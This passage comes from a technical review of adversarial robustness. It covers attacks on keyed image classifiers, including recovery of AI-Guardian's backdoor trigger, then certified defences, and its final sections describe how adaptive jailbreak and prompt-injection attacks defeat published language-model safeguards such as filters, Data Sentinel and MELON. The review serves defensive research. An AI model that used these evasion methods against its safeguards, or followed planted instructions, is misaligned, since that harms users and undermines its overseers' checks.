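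The fully fine-tuned models look strong, but the adaptive attack, which used a guessed key, did worse against them than the attack that ignored the defence. This suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. MaungMaung and colleagues did not combine several guessed keys or attack the defended model through queries.

The model's structure also gives reason to doubt the defence. The first layer of this transformer cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and applies the same linear operation to each. All three block sizes divide a patch evenly, so rearranging the layer's weights could undo the shuffle completely. The keyed model would then behave exactly like the public model and have the same adversarial examples. Fine-tuning evidently did not produce this arrangement, since examples from the public model transferred badly. But the key does not prevent it, so the protection depends on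 how training happens to go.

### Bypassing the key

Taran and colleagues had argued that an attacker could not train a "bypass" around the secret transformation without seeing its output. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, built one that doesn't need the output. Their attacker lacks the key but has the classifier's trained weights and its training data:

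1. Put a new trainable network h in front of the classifier f, where the secret transformation would be.
2. Keep f fixed and train h until f(h(x)) gives the right labels for ordinary training images.
3. Compute adversarial examples against f(h(x)) with a standard attack and submit them to the real system.

The network h does not have to resemble the real transformation, and training it does not reveal the key. Against the Kiya group's block shuffle on CIFAR-10, this attack cut accuracy from 96.98% to 0%, both at an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps and at an L2 budget of 0.5. The other attacks that Rusu and colleagues tried within the L2 budget left accuracy at about 69%.

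The result does not refute Taran and colleagues' claim, because their attacker has no access to the weights. It matters more for models on phones, because anyone can buy the phone, and its memory holds the weights and probably the key. The defence could still help if adversarial examples made on one phone fail on others, which again depends on whether they transfer between keys.

Rusu and colleagues also designed their own keyed defence, LINAC, which resisted the bypass better. For each picture, it trains a small network to output the colour at any pixel position. The classifier then receives the values from this network's middle layer instead of the colours. A 64-bit key determines the small network's starting weights and the order in which it is trained on the pixels. The classifier was 93% accurate with the right key. Across 100,000 random keys, each tried on 100 images, its accuracy averaged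 about 30% and never exceeded 57%.

LINAC's measured robustness fell as the attacks improved. Its accuracy at 8 brightness steps was 81.91% on examples from an ordinary network, 75.64% on examples from ten LINAC networks with keys chosen by the attacker, and 37.04% when any of 23 source models could supply the example. The bypass alone reduced it to 35.32%. Rusu and colleagues state that they do not claim the classifier is robust.

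They also assumed that the attacker cannot obtain the real system's answers to new images, but a secret key does not restrict that access. Any customer can submit images and get answers. A query attack uses these answers and needs neither gradients nor the key. It treats the transformation and the classifier as a single function, which stays the same from one query to the next because the key does not change.

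### Different keys for different customers

*The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2019) detects suspicious inputs using limits on the values in a network's hidden layers. The key is the choice of limits and where they apply. Training penalises the network whenever values exceed the limits, so ordinary inputs rarely push values past them. The finished system raises an alarm when an input does. Checking the limits takes almost no computation at run time, which suits cheap devices.

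A manufacturer could thus sell one version to the mass market and another to industry, and according to Shumailov and colleagues, adversarial examples for the first would be useless against the second. They did not test this. They did train the same digit network with three different sets of limits and run standard attacks against each:

| Attack | Detected, limits 1 | Detected, limits 2 | Detected, limits 3 |
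|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| PGD | 94% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepFool | 1% | 12% | 6% |

An attacker using DeepFool doesn't need to know which version a customer bought. Shumailov and colleagues accept that iterative attacks can break the defence and recommend it only against attacks that require little computation.

Their answer to an attacker who works out the limits is to change the key. In all these defences, however, the network learns to work with one particular key, so changing it means training again. LINAC, for example, has poor accuracy with any key other than the one it was trained on. On ImageNet, full fine-tuning took about 900 minutes on four A100 processors, or 60 processor-hours per key. That is practical for one server, but the manufacturer with a million devices would need 60 million processor-hours to give each device its own key, whereas a cipher would need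 only 16 random bytes per device. LoRA reduces the training time to about 20 hours per key, but the guessed-key attack defeated that version.

### AI-Guardian

Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, turned a known attack into a defence. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone trains into a model, so that a particular pattern in the input, the trigger, makes it give a chosen answer. AI-Guardian's backdoor has three secret parts: a mask M that marks which pixels to keep, a pattern Z that fills in the others, and a permutation π of the class labels. The system adds the trigger to every input:

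$$t(x) = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot Z.$$

The model f gives an ordinary image its correct label y, but gives the same image the label π(y) when the trigger is added. To classify x, the system adds the trigger to get t(x), computes f(t(x)), and reverses the permutation π. If π turns 3 into 7, the model labels a triggered 3 as a 7, and the system converts this back to 3. Adversarial examples computed on f alone should fail once the trigger is added.

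Zhu and colleagues reported that this lowered the success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, while reducing ordinary accuracy by 0.9% and increasing running time by 0.36%. They acknowledged that the defender must keep the trigger secure and that the method has no theoretical guarantee. They also reported that existing methods could not recover the trigger.

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered all three secrets with a new method and had GPT-4 write the code. Under the original threat model, the attacker has full access to f and can see the defended system's class scores for any input.

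1. **The mask.** Send a black image, then the same image with one pixel changed. If the scores are identical, the system overwrites that pixel. For MNIST this takes 785 queries.
2. **The permutation.** Because of the backdoor, f is unusually easy to push from y to π(y). For every pair of classes, run ten steps of a gradient attack on f and see which wrong label is easiest to reach. This takes no queries.
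3. **The pattern.** Adjust a trial pattern until f, with the mask and permutation now known, gives the same scores as the defended system. Each answer contains ten scores, so about 78 images are enough, and the attacker can reuse those from the first step.

Carlini trained 100 models for each step, and the recovery was exact every time. The attacker can then run an ordinary gradient attack on the complete system. On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.25, Carlini reports a claimed robustness of 98%, which fell to 8% under his attack. The 8% seems to be the share of images that did not receive the attacker's chosen label, since on the official models the attack produced that label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. Zhu and colleagues, who had released their code and commented on drafts, acknowledged that the attack fools their defence.

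AI-Guardian's key therefore fails both tests for a secret, because attackers can recover it through queries and replacing it means retraining the model. Carlini adds that the original paper never defines the set of possible triggers and suggests that users "try different patterns", so there is no set procedure even for choosing a new key. If the model returned only labels, attackers could not compare scores exactly, but Carlini also found an attack that needs no queries and works somewhat less well.

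An attacker may not need the exact trigger either. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that patterns other than the planted one can activate a backdoor, and that they still work after the defender has neutralised the original. The paper did not examine AI-Guardian, but if AI-Guardian's backdoor behaves the same way, many other patterns would work in place of its secret trigger.

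### What a cipher has and these defences lack

The attacker's goal can be defined exactly for a keyed classifier, as it is for a cipher. The defender draws a secret key k and publishes everything else. The attacker may query the system F_k, then receives an image x with label y, and wins by finding an x' within the perturbation budget for which F_k(x') ≠ y.

A security reduction turns any efficient attacker who often wins this game into an efficient method of finding k, or of solving some other problem believed to be hard. With such a reduction, the length of the key would matter, because an attacker who could not find the key could not win. Without one, a huge number of possible keys rules out only the attack that tries them all. None of the keyed defences described here comes with a reduction. For a linear classifier with permuted pixels, no reduction to finding the key can exist, because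 the attacker wins without the key.

Not every cipher has such a proof, and confidence in the standard block ciphers rests mostly on decades of failed attempts to break them. But cryptographers count a cipher as broken if someone can tell its output from random data much faster than by trying keys, so those attempts include attacks that don't recover the key. Tests of keyed classifiers have been narrower, mostly covering adversarial examples transferred from a few substitute models.

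Ciphers and classifiers also have conflicting requirements. A good cipher turns two almost identical messages into outputs with no visible relation, but a classifier has to recognise the same cat in two slightly different photographs. Its keyed transformation must therefore preserve much of the similarity between them, which an attacker can exploit.

Recent keyed designs for other purposes make more modest claims. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) uses a key to rearrange and rescale a model's internal channels, which makes the sensitive weights harder to find for someone tampering with the stored model. A layer with 64 channels has over 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but the paper claims only to make attacks harder, not to provide cryptographic secrecy. *Keyed Chaotic Dynamics for Privacy-Preserving Neural Inference* (2025) scrambles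 data to protect privacy and warns that its method does not replace conventional encryption. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) locks a model so that it works properly only on inputs with a secret trigger. When a standard recovery tool searched for the trigger, its best result gave only 31.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. AI-Guardian had also passed tests of this kind, but *Authority Backdoor* includes a recovery attack designed for its own defence as well.

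A real reduction to a hard computational problem may still be possible. Garg and colleagues argued in 2020 that robust classification could rest on computational hardness, as cryptography does. Adversarial examples would still exist, but no attacker with realistic computing power could find them. Rusu and colleagues found the argument convincing but wrote in 2022 that building such a classifier for images remained an open problem.

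## Defences that remain valid when fully disclosed

A classifier does not need a secret key as a cipher does, because it has no message to hide. If no perturbation within the budget changes its answer, an attacker who has read the weights, the code and the designer's notes will still fail. Designers use adversarial training, Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing to try to achieve this. They build the first two into the model, but they can wrap smoothing around a classifier that somebody else trained.

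### Training against the worst case

In the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the designer looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the designer's problem, which is to choose weights that keep this worst loss low on average. Training works on both in turn:

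1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD against the current weights to find a damaging perturbation for each image.
2. Compute how the loss on the perturbed images changes with each weight.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, throw the perturbations away and take the next batch.

With seven PGD steps, this needs about eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

In adversarial training, the attacker already has the information that disclosure would provide. PGD uses the network's exact current weights and runs again after every update, so a change that defeats only the previous batch's perturbations has no lasting benefit. The designer also sets the weights before the attacker responds, as in deployment.

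A later attacker can gain at most the difference between the loss PGD reaches and the true maximum. Suppose PGD raises the average loss to 1.0 and no perturbation within the budget could raise it above 1.1. Even a perfect attack, designed with full knowledge of the network, could then add at most 0.1. A designer who never trained or tested against an informed attacker has no reason to expect such a small gap.

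However, nobody knows the 1.1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the inner maximum can only be approximated, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The network can also lower that bound by making the training attack fail, as happened with training on single FGSM steps. The case for adversarial training therefore depends on the fact that later attacks have not done much better than PGD.

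### What adversarial training achieves now

That evidence is fairly strong. Early attacks left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 46–47% accuracy, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now gives it 44.04%. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on every entry and also list the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. These are some of the entries for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps, as of April 2026:

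| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same with MeanSparse added | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The leading network, at 73.71%, is a very large model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The basic method is still to train on the worst perturbations the designer can find.

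MeanSparse is added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to add one or two points of robust accuracy to each of the two networks tested. When testers used BPDA to get past it, both networks were slightly less robust than without it. MeanSparse had obstructed AutoAttack, and the robustness that remained came from the networks' original training.

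On ImageNet the usual L∞ budget is 4 brightness steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's best ImageNet network has 78.80% accuracy without an attack and 62.12% under AutoAttack. This network also uses MeanSparse, so the 62.12% may be a little too high. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that training on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images, beat the earlier ImageNet record by 11.4 points. That record was probably just under 60%, which would put the new result near 71%.

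Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared networks on the leaderboard with normally trained ones of the same architecture and found that the leaderboard networks' accuracy without an attack was, on average, 7.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet. These averages include many older networks. The leading CIFAR-10 network is 93.68% accurate on ordinary images, about six points below the best ordinary classifier of any architecture.

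Further progress by the same route looks likely to take far more computation. Brau and colleagues report that training a CIFAR-10 network to about 74% robust accuracy took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The trend that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

### A limit on how fast the answer can change

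Adversarial training makes adversarial examples rarer without proving that any particular image is safe. A certificate proves that one image is safe within one distance.

One way to obtain it uses a Lipschitz constant. Let F(x) be the vector of logits. The network has Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm if

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x'-x\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

Let m be the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. For the runner-up to catch up, the cheapest way is to lower the top logit by m/2 and raise the other by m/2. That moves the logits a distance of √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. Since the logits move at most L times as far as the input, no input change smaller than

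$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the answer. With L = 1 and top logits of 2.0 and 1.3, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is about 0.49.

Defensive distillation had no such bound, since it made the gradients small only at the data points. Checking more points would not have established one, because the model's output can change sharply between any two of them.

A large margin is no substitute for the bound either. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in L2 distance was enough to eliminate it. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance.

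### Building the limit into the layers

Nearly every standard network without attention layers has some finite L, but the designer needs to find a small one. For a linear layer, L is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has L = 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound for the whole network, but it is often too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

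Designers therefore try to hold every layer to a factor of 1. The penalty in Parseval networks pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves all distances. Brau and colleagues explain that only a few correction steps are practical after each weight update, so the matrices are approximately orthogonal and the strict bound no longer holds.

Later designs make it impossible to choose a matrix that breaks the rule. For example, training can adjust an unrestricted square matrix θ while the layer uses

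$$W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top),$$

which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has a single free number a, and W is a rotation by the angle a. Training can pick any angle, and no rotation stretches anything.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) go further in *LipNeXt* and move the weights directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. They also had to replace convolution, the operation that normally combines neighbouring pixels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the picture and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices and shifts some of the results sideways, up or down.

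A network can obey the limit and still give tiny certificates, so the training loss has to demand wide margins. One common choice is

$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - m\big),$$

where m is now the lead of the correct class. With L = 1 and a target radius of 0.5, the loss stays positive until the correct logit leads by 0.71.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. It is a lower limit on the network's accuracy under any attack within that radius, whereas accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper limit. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a convolutional design from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Both have L = 1.

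| Network | Test images | L2 radius | No attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 81.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, trained for a small radius | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
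| LipNeXt, trained for a large radius | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ImageNet networks have two billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising with size. On CIFAR-10, the fair comparison of the designs uses the LipNeXt version trained without synthetic images, which certified 73.2% at the smaller radius and 43.3% at the larger one. Much of the gain in the table therefore comes from more data and a bigger network.

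These methods do not yet extend to standard transformers. An attention layer multiplies its input by quantities that depend on that input, so there is no upper limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The proof also covers only the mathematics, and the program that issues certificates can still contain errors. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration it certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. One common source of error is a method that estimates a matrix's stretching factor from below. Stopping it early makes L too small and every certified radius too large. Outsiders could find the errors because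 the code was public, which is the benefit Saltzer and Schroeder expected from open design.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates without controlling the network's layers at all. Take any classifier f, add normally distributed noise n with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and return the label that f gives most often:

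$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x+n) = c\big], \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the winning label has probability at least p, with p above one half, no change with an L2 size below

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter g's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left.

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and a share p of that cloud lies in the region that f labels "cat", say. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. The cat region might have any shape, but the one that loses most from a given move has a flat boundary at right angles to it. In this worst case the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image, and after a move of size s the share still inside is

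$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - s/\sigma\big).$$

The share falls to one half exactly when s reaches the certified radius.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. A change of size 0.4 can lower the vote for "cat" from 90% to 68% at worst, so the label stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so an attacker who spreads the 0.64 evenly can change each by 0.64/√3,072 = 0.0116, or about 3 of the 255 brightness steps. The certificate therefore covers L∞ changes of only about 3 steps, while the usual budget is 8.

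The radius can be larger when the remaining votes are scattered. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, it is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, this gives 0.38, compared with 0.13 from the formula that uses p_A alone.

Brau and colleagues show that smoothing is a Lipschitz method. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share gives a score that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of input change, however abruptly f changes. The averaging creates the smoothness that a designer would otherwise have to build into the layers.

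In practice nobody can compute the vote exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample. If 930 of 1,000 noisy copies are labelled "cat", the true probability might be lower than 93%, but a standard calculation gives 99.9% confidence that it is at least about 90%. The system then certifies 0.64 and accepts a 0.1% risk that the sample was misleading.

### Why the noise can be public

The proof covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker who knows σ, the noise distribution and all the weights, so publishing them cannot produce a counterexample. The ideal smoothed classifier g is deterministic, because each label has a fixed probability for a given image.

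Only the sample used to estimate the vote is random, and its exact draws must be unpredictable. An attacker who knew all 1,000 noise patterns in advance could look for a change that fools most of those particular copies. Drawing fresh noise for each query prevents this, and keeping that noise secret is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

The vote also protects against attackers who resubmit the same image. In the example above, a change of size 0.4 might make "cat" lose on 32% of noisy copies, but a majority vote over 1,000 copies will almost never be wrong. Smoothing works, unlike the random transformations of 2018, because averaging over the draws removes most of the randomness.

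### Denoised smoothing

The proof allows any base classifier, but an ordinary one recognises very little in heavily noisy images, and a low vote share gives no useful certificate. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that designers normally have to train the base classifier on noisy or adversarial images, so they cannot use an existing one as it is.

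*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun et al., 2020) solves this by placing a trained denoiser D in front of an unmodified classifier f. The system adds noise to the input, removes it with D, classifies the result with f, and takes a vote over many draws. The certificate needs no new proof because D followed by f is just another base classifier. A poor denoiser splits the votes and shrinks the certified radius, but the guarantee still holds.

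On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 with smoothing but no denoiser had a certified accuracy of 4% at an L2 radius of 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33% when Salman and colleagues could use the classifier's gradients to train the denoiser, and to 31% when they could not, so knowing the classifier's internals helped very little.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the need to train even the denoiser. They used a public diffusion model, which already knows how to remove exactly this kind of noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) gives the procedure for each noisy copy:

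1. Choose the point in the diffusion process where the noise has the wanted strength, which means finding α such that σ² = (1 − α)/α. Add noise up to that point, as in DiffPure.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image.
3. Pass the estimate to the classifier and record its label.

If σ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues ran the model once per copy instead of denoising in many steps. Their classifier was a public vision transformer with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, and they did not change its weights. They used more noise for larger radii.

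| L2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% |

At a radius of 1.0, this is well above LipNeXt's 22.4%. However, the comparison favours the larger pretrained models, and LipNeXt's certificates have no risk of sampling error.

Later work has tried to improve the denoising. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) compares the single-step method with multi-step methods on 250 ImageNet photographs. The extra steps produce more natural pictures, but each step adds fresh noise, and the resulting variation systematically lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Taking a majority vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy raised certified accuracy but, surprisingly, lowered accuracy on unaltered images further.

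Denoised smoothing is the closest anyone has come to the defence that Guo and colleagues wanted in 2018. It doesn't change the classifier, works with any other classifier for the same images, and needs only the labels the classifier returns. Like their transformations, it randomly alters an image and then tries to restore it. DiffPure does much the same with a diffusion model, but it has no certificate because it lacks a vote and a bound on how much the vote can change.

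The 2018 transformations and denoised smoothing can be roughly compared at the same attack strength. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy of the transformations to 0% with changes of 1% of the image's L2 norm. If a typical colour value is around 0.5, that is an L2 size of about 2 for an ImageNet photograph. At that size, denoised smoothing certifies almost 30% of images. Apart from the small risk of sampling error, no future attack within that radius can invalidate those guarantees.

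### What certificates cost

Smoothing is slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify an image, and with a denoiser each copy passes through two large networks. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. A Lipschitz-bounded network computes its certificate from the logits of a single pass, so it suits systems that must react quickly, but designers must train it from scratch.

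Both methods reduce ordinary accuracy. In the denoised system, it fell from 88.6% to 82.8% for the smallest radius in the table and to 60.0% for the largest, because noise strong enough to hide a large perturbation also hides part of the picture. The certificate doesn't protect against the resulting mistakes. It proves only that the answer will stay the same, so if the system confidently calls a cat a dog, every image within the radius is certified as a dog.

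The radii are small compared with the attacks described earlier. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, comes to about a third of one brightness step per number. An 8-bit image cannot store a change that small, although an attacker can concentrate the same 0.5 on a few pixels. At such distances, the measured accuracy of adversarially trained networks is higher than certified accuracy. Bunzel gives 87.28% under AutoAttack for the best CIFAR-10 network at an L2 budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42. Some of that difference may disappear as attacks improve, and some exists because a proof usually guarantees less than the network can withstand.

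Designers must still choose a norm. BRONet is certified on 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at its smallest L2 radius, 0.14, but its accuracy falls to 21.0% under an L∞ attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps. This does not contradict the certificate, because such an attack can have an L2 size of up to 1.74, more than twelve times the certified radius.

Enlarging an L2 certificate until it covers a useful L∞ budget soon becomes impractical. A change of 4 brightness steps to every number in an ImageNet picture has an L2 size of about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the sample shows only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 6.1 would need a σ of 1.6, when the whole range from black to white is 1.

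Other methods prove L∞ robustness directly. A verifier can search for a proof about a finished network, but deciding whether an ordinary ReLU network is robust is NP-complete, so a complete search can become impractical as networks grow. Designers can instead train a network to make the proof easy, for instance by tracking the range that each internal value can take. In the BRONet paper's comparison, networks trained this way certify at most 35.3% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8 brightness steps, and correctly classify at most 52.0% of unaltered images. RobustBench lists a similar network with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%. A better attack could therefore lower the measured figure by at most 0.4 points, but the network already misclassifies more than half of unaltered images.

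## Language-model safeguards tested by attackers who know them

To protect a language model, developers can use a model-specific defence, fine-tuning the model (training it further) to refuse certain requests or ignore certain instructions. They can also leave the model unchanged and add warnings to its prompt or filter its inputs or outputs. These defences are model-agnostic, since the same prompts and filters can serve many models.

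These safeguards target two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in text the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user's wishes. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, language models that can use tools such as an email account or a payment system.

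### Twelve safeguards under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published safeguards. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The designers had typically tested their safeguards with a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and gave the attacker ample computing power. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle for both choices, although it covers only what the attacker knows. They justify the computing power by arguing that a defence is not secure in the way a cipher is if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

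| Kind of safeguard | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Secret | MELON | 95% |

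The rates come from different benchmarks, so they do not rank the designs.

Spotlighting marks untrusted text with delimiters and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated emails, bank payments and similar tasks while reading planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95%. The same types of attack worked with and without the defensive prompts.

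The three trained safeguards failed in the same way as the image classifiers trained on single FGSM steps. Their training used attacks prepared in advance, and the models did not learn to resist new ones. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made image classifiers robust only when it recomputed the attacks during training, as Mądry and colleagues did. Doing this for text would take a lot of computation, because one standard automated attack on language models uses 256,000 queries to produce one short string.

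The filters are separate classifiers that look for malicious text. The attacker could see their confidence scores, which many outsiders could not, so the attack success rates may be somewhat higher than in a real deployment. But many of the successful texts looked so ordinary that a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much harmless text. Attacks succeeded against Model Armor, a proprietary Google product, even though its design is private. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers because they are easy to add.

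Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection, and raises an alarm if the model fails. The defender can easily replace the word, but as with the keyed image classifiers, an attacker can succeed without knowing the secret. The planted text only has to change the model's main task while leaving the model able to repeat the word.

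The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a hidden, harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent tries to use the same tools again, the text it read is probably the cause. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew everything about the defence and 76% when the attacker knew nothing about it, so keeping MELON secret would not have stopped most attacks.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time, meaning that at least one of them succeeded in each scenario.

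Safeguards based on training, prompting and filtering all failed under adaptive attack, but training and prompting can look effective against fixed attacks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used fixed attacks to test agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Training with MetaSecAlign lowered the attack success rate against a 70-billion-parameter model from 29.6% to 7.8%. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable there, warnings in the prompt lowered the average rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while two general-purpose filters lowered it only to about 44%.

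### Limiting what an agent can do

Other designers assume the planted text will sometimes fool the model, and limit the damage it can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, works out the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later cannot add steps. It also labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the labels before the agent uses a tool.

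Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, placed a checkpoint between the agent and its tools:

1. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model turns the user's request into a policy, a list of rules about which tools the agent may use and with what settings.
2. An ordinary program compares every attempted tool call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. As the agent learns more, the language model may propose a new policy.
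4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies.

If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change needs approval.

Suppose a user wants a summary of their last 20 emails posted to their own Slack account. The policy allows the agent to read 20 emails and to send Slack messages to that account. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to forward the inbox to a stranger, the program blocks the attempt because no rule allows sending email. The planted text may also lead the model that writes the policy to propose a rule allowing the forwarding. In that case, the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion of the policy, and a person has to approve it.

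Progent fits Kerckhoffs's principle well because none of its design needs to be secret. Its program checks only the tool and its settings, so an attacker who has read every rule still cannot write an email that makes a forbidden call permissible. Knowing how a filter works, by contrast, helps an attacker choose words that will get past it, because the filter checks the attacker's own text.

On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. That test approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the approval requirement did not contribute to the result. The rate was 2.5% with a policy fixed at the start, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on the model that writes the policy, again with automatic approval, and the attack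 success rate rose only marginally.

The guarantee covers only which actions the agent takes, so an attacker can still do harm through permitted ones. In the example above, the policy lets the agent send its user a Slack message with any content, including a false summary. Shi and colleagues left two of AgentDojo's attacks out of their tests because they steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, which no rule about permitted tools would prevent. Users can also mistakenly approve a harmful expansion of the policy.

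*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) discusses further gaps. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways information can leak past its checks. Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted text, for example by adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but users may tire of these requests and approve everything.

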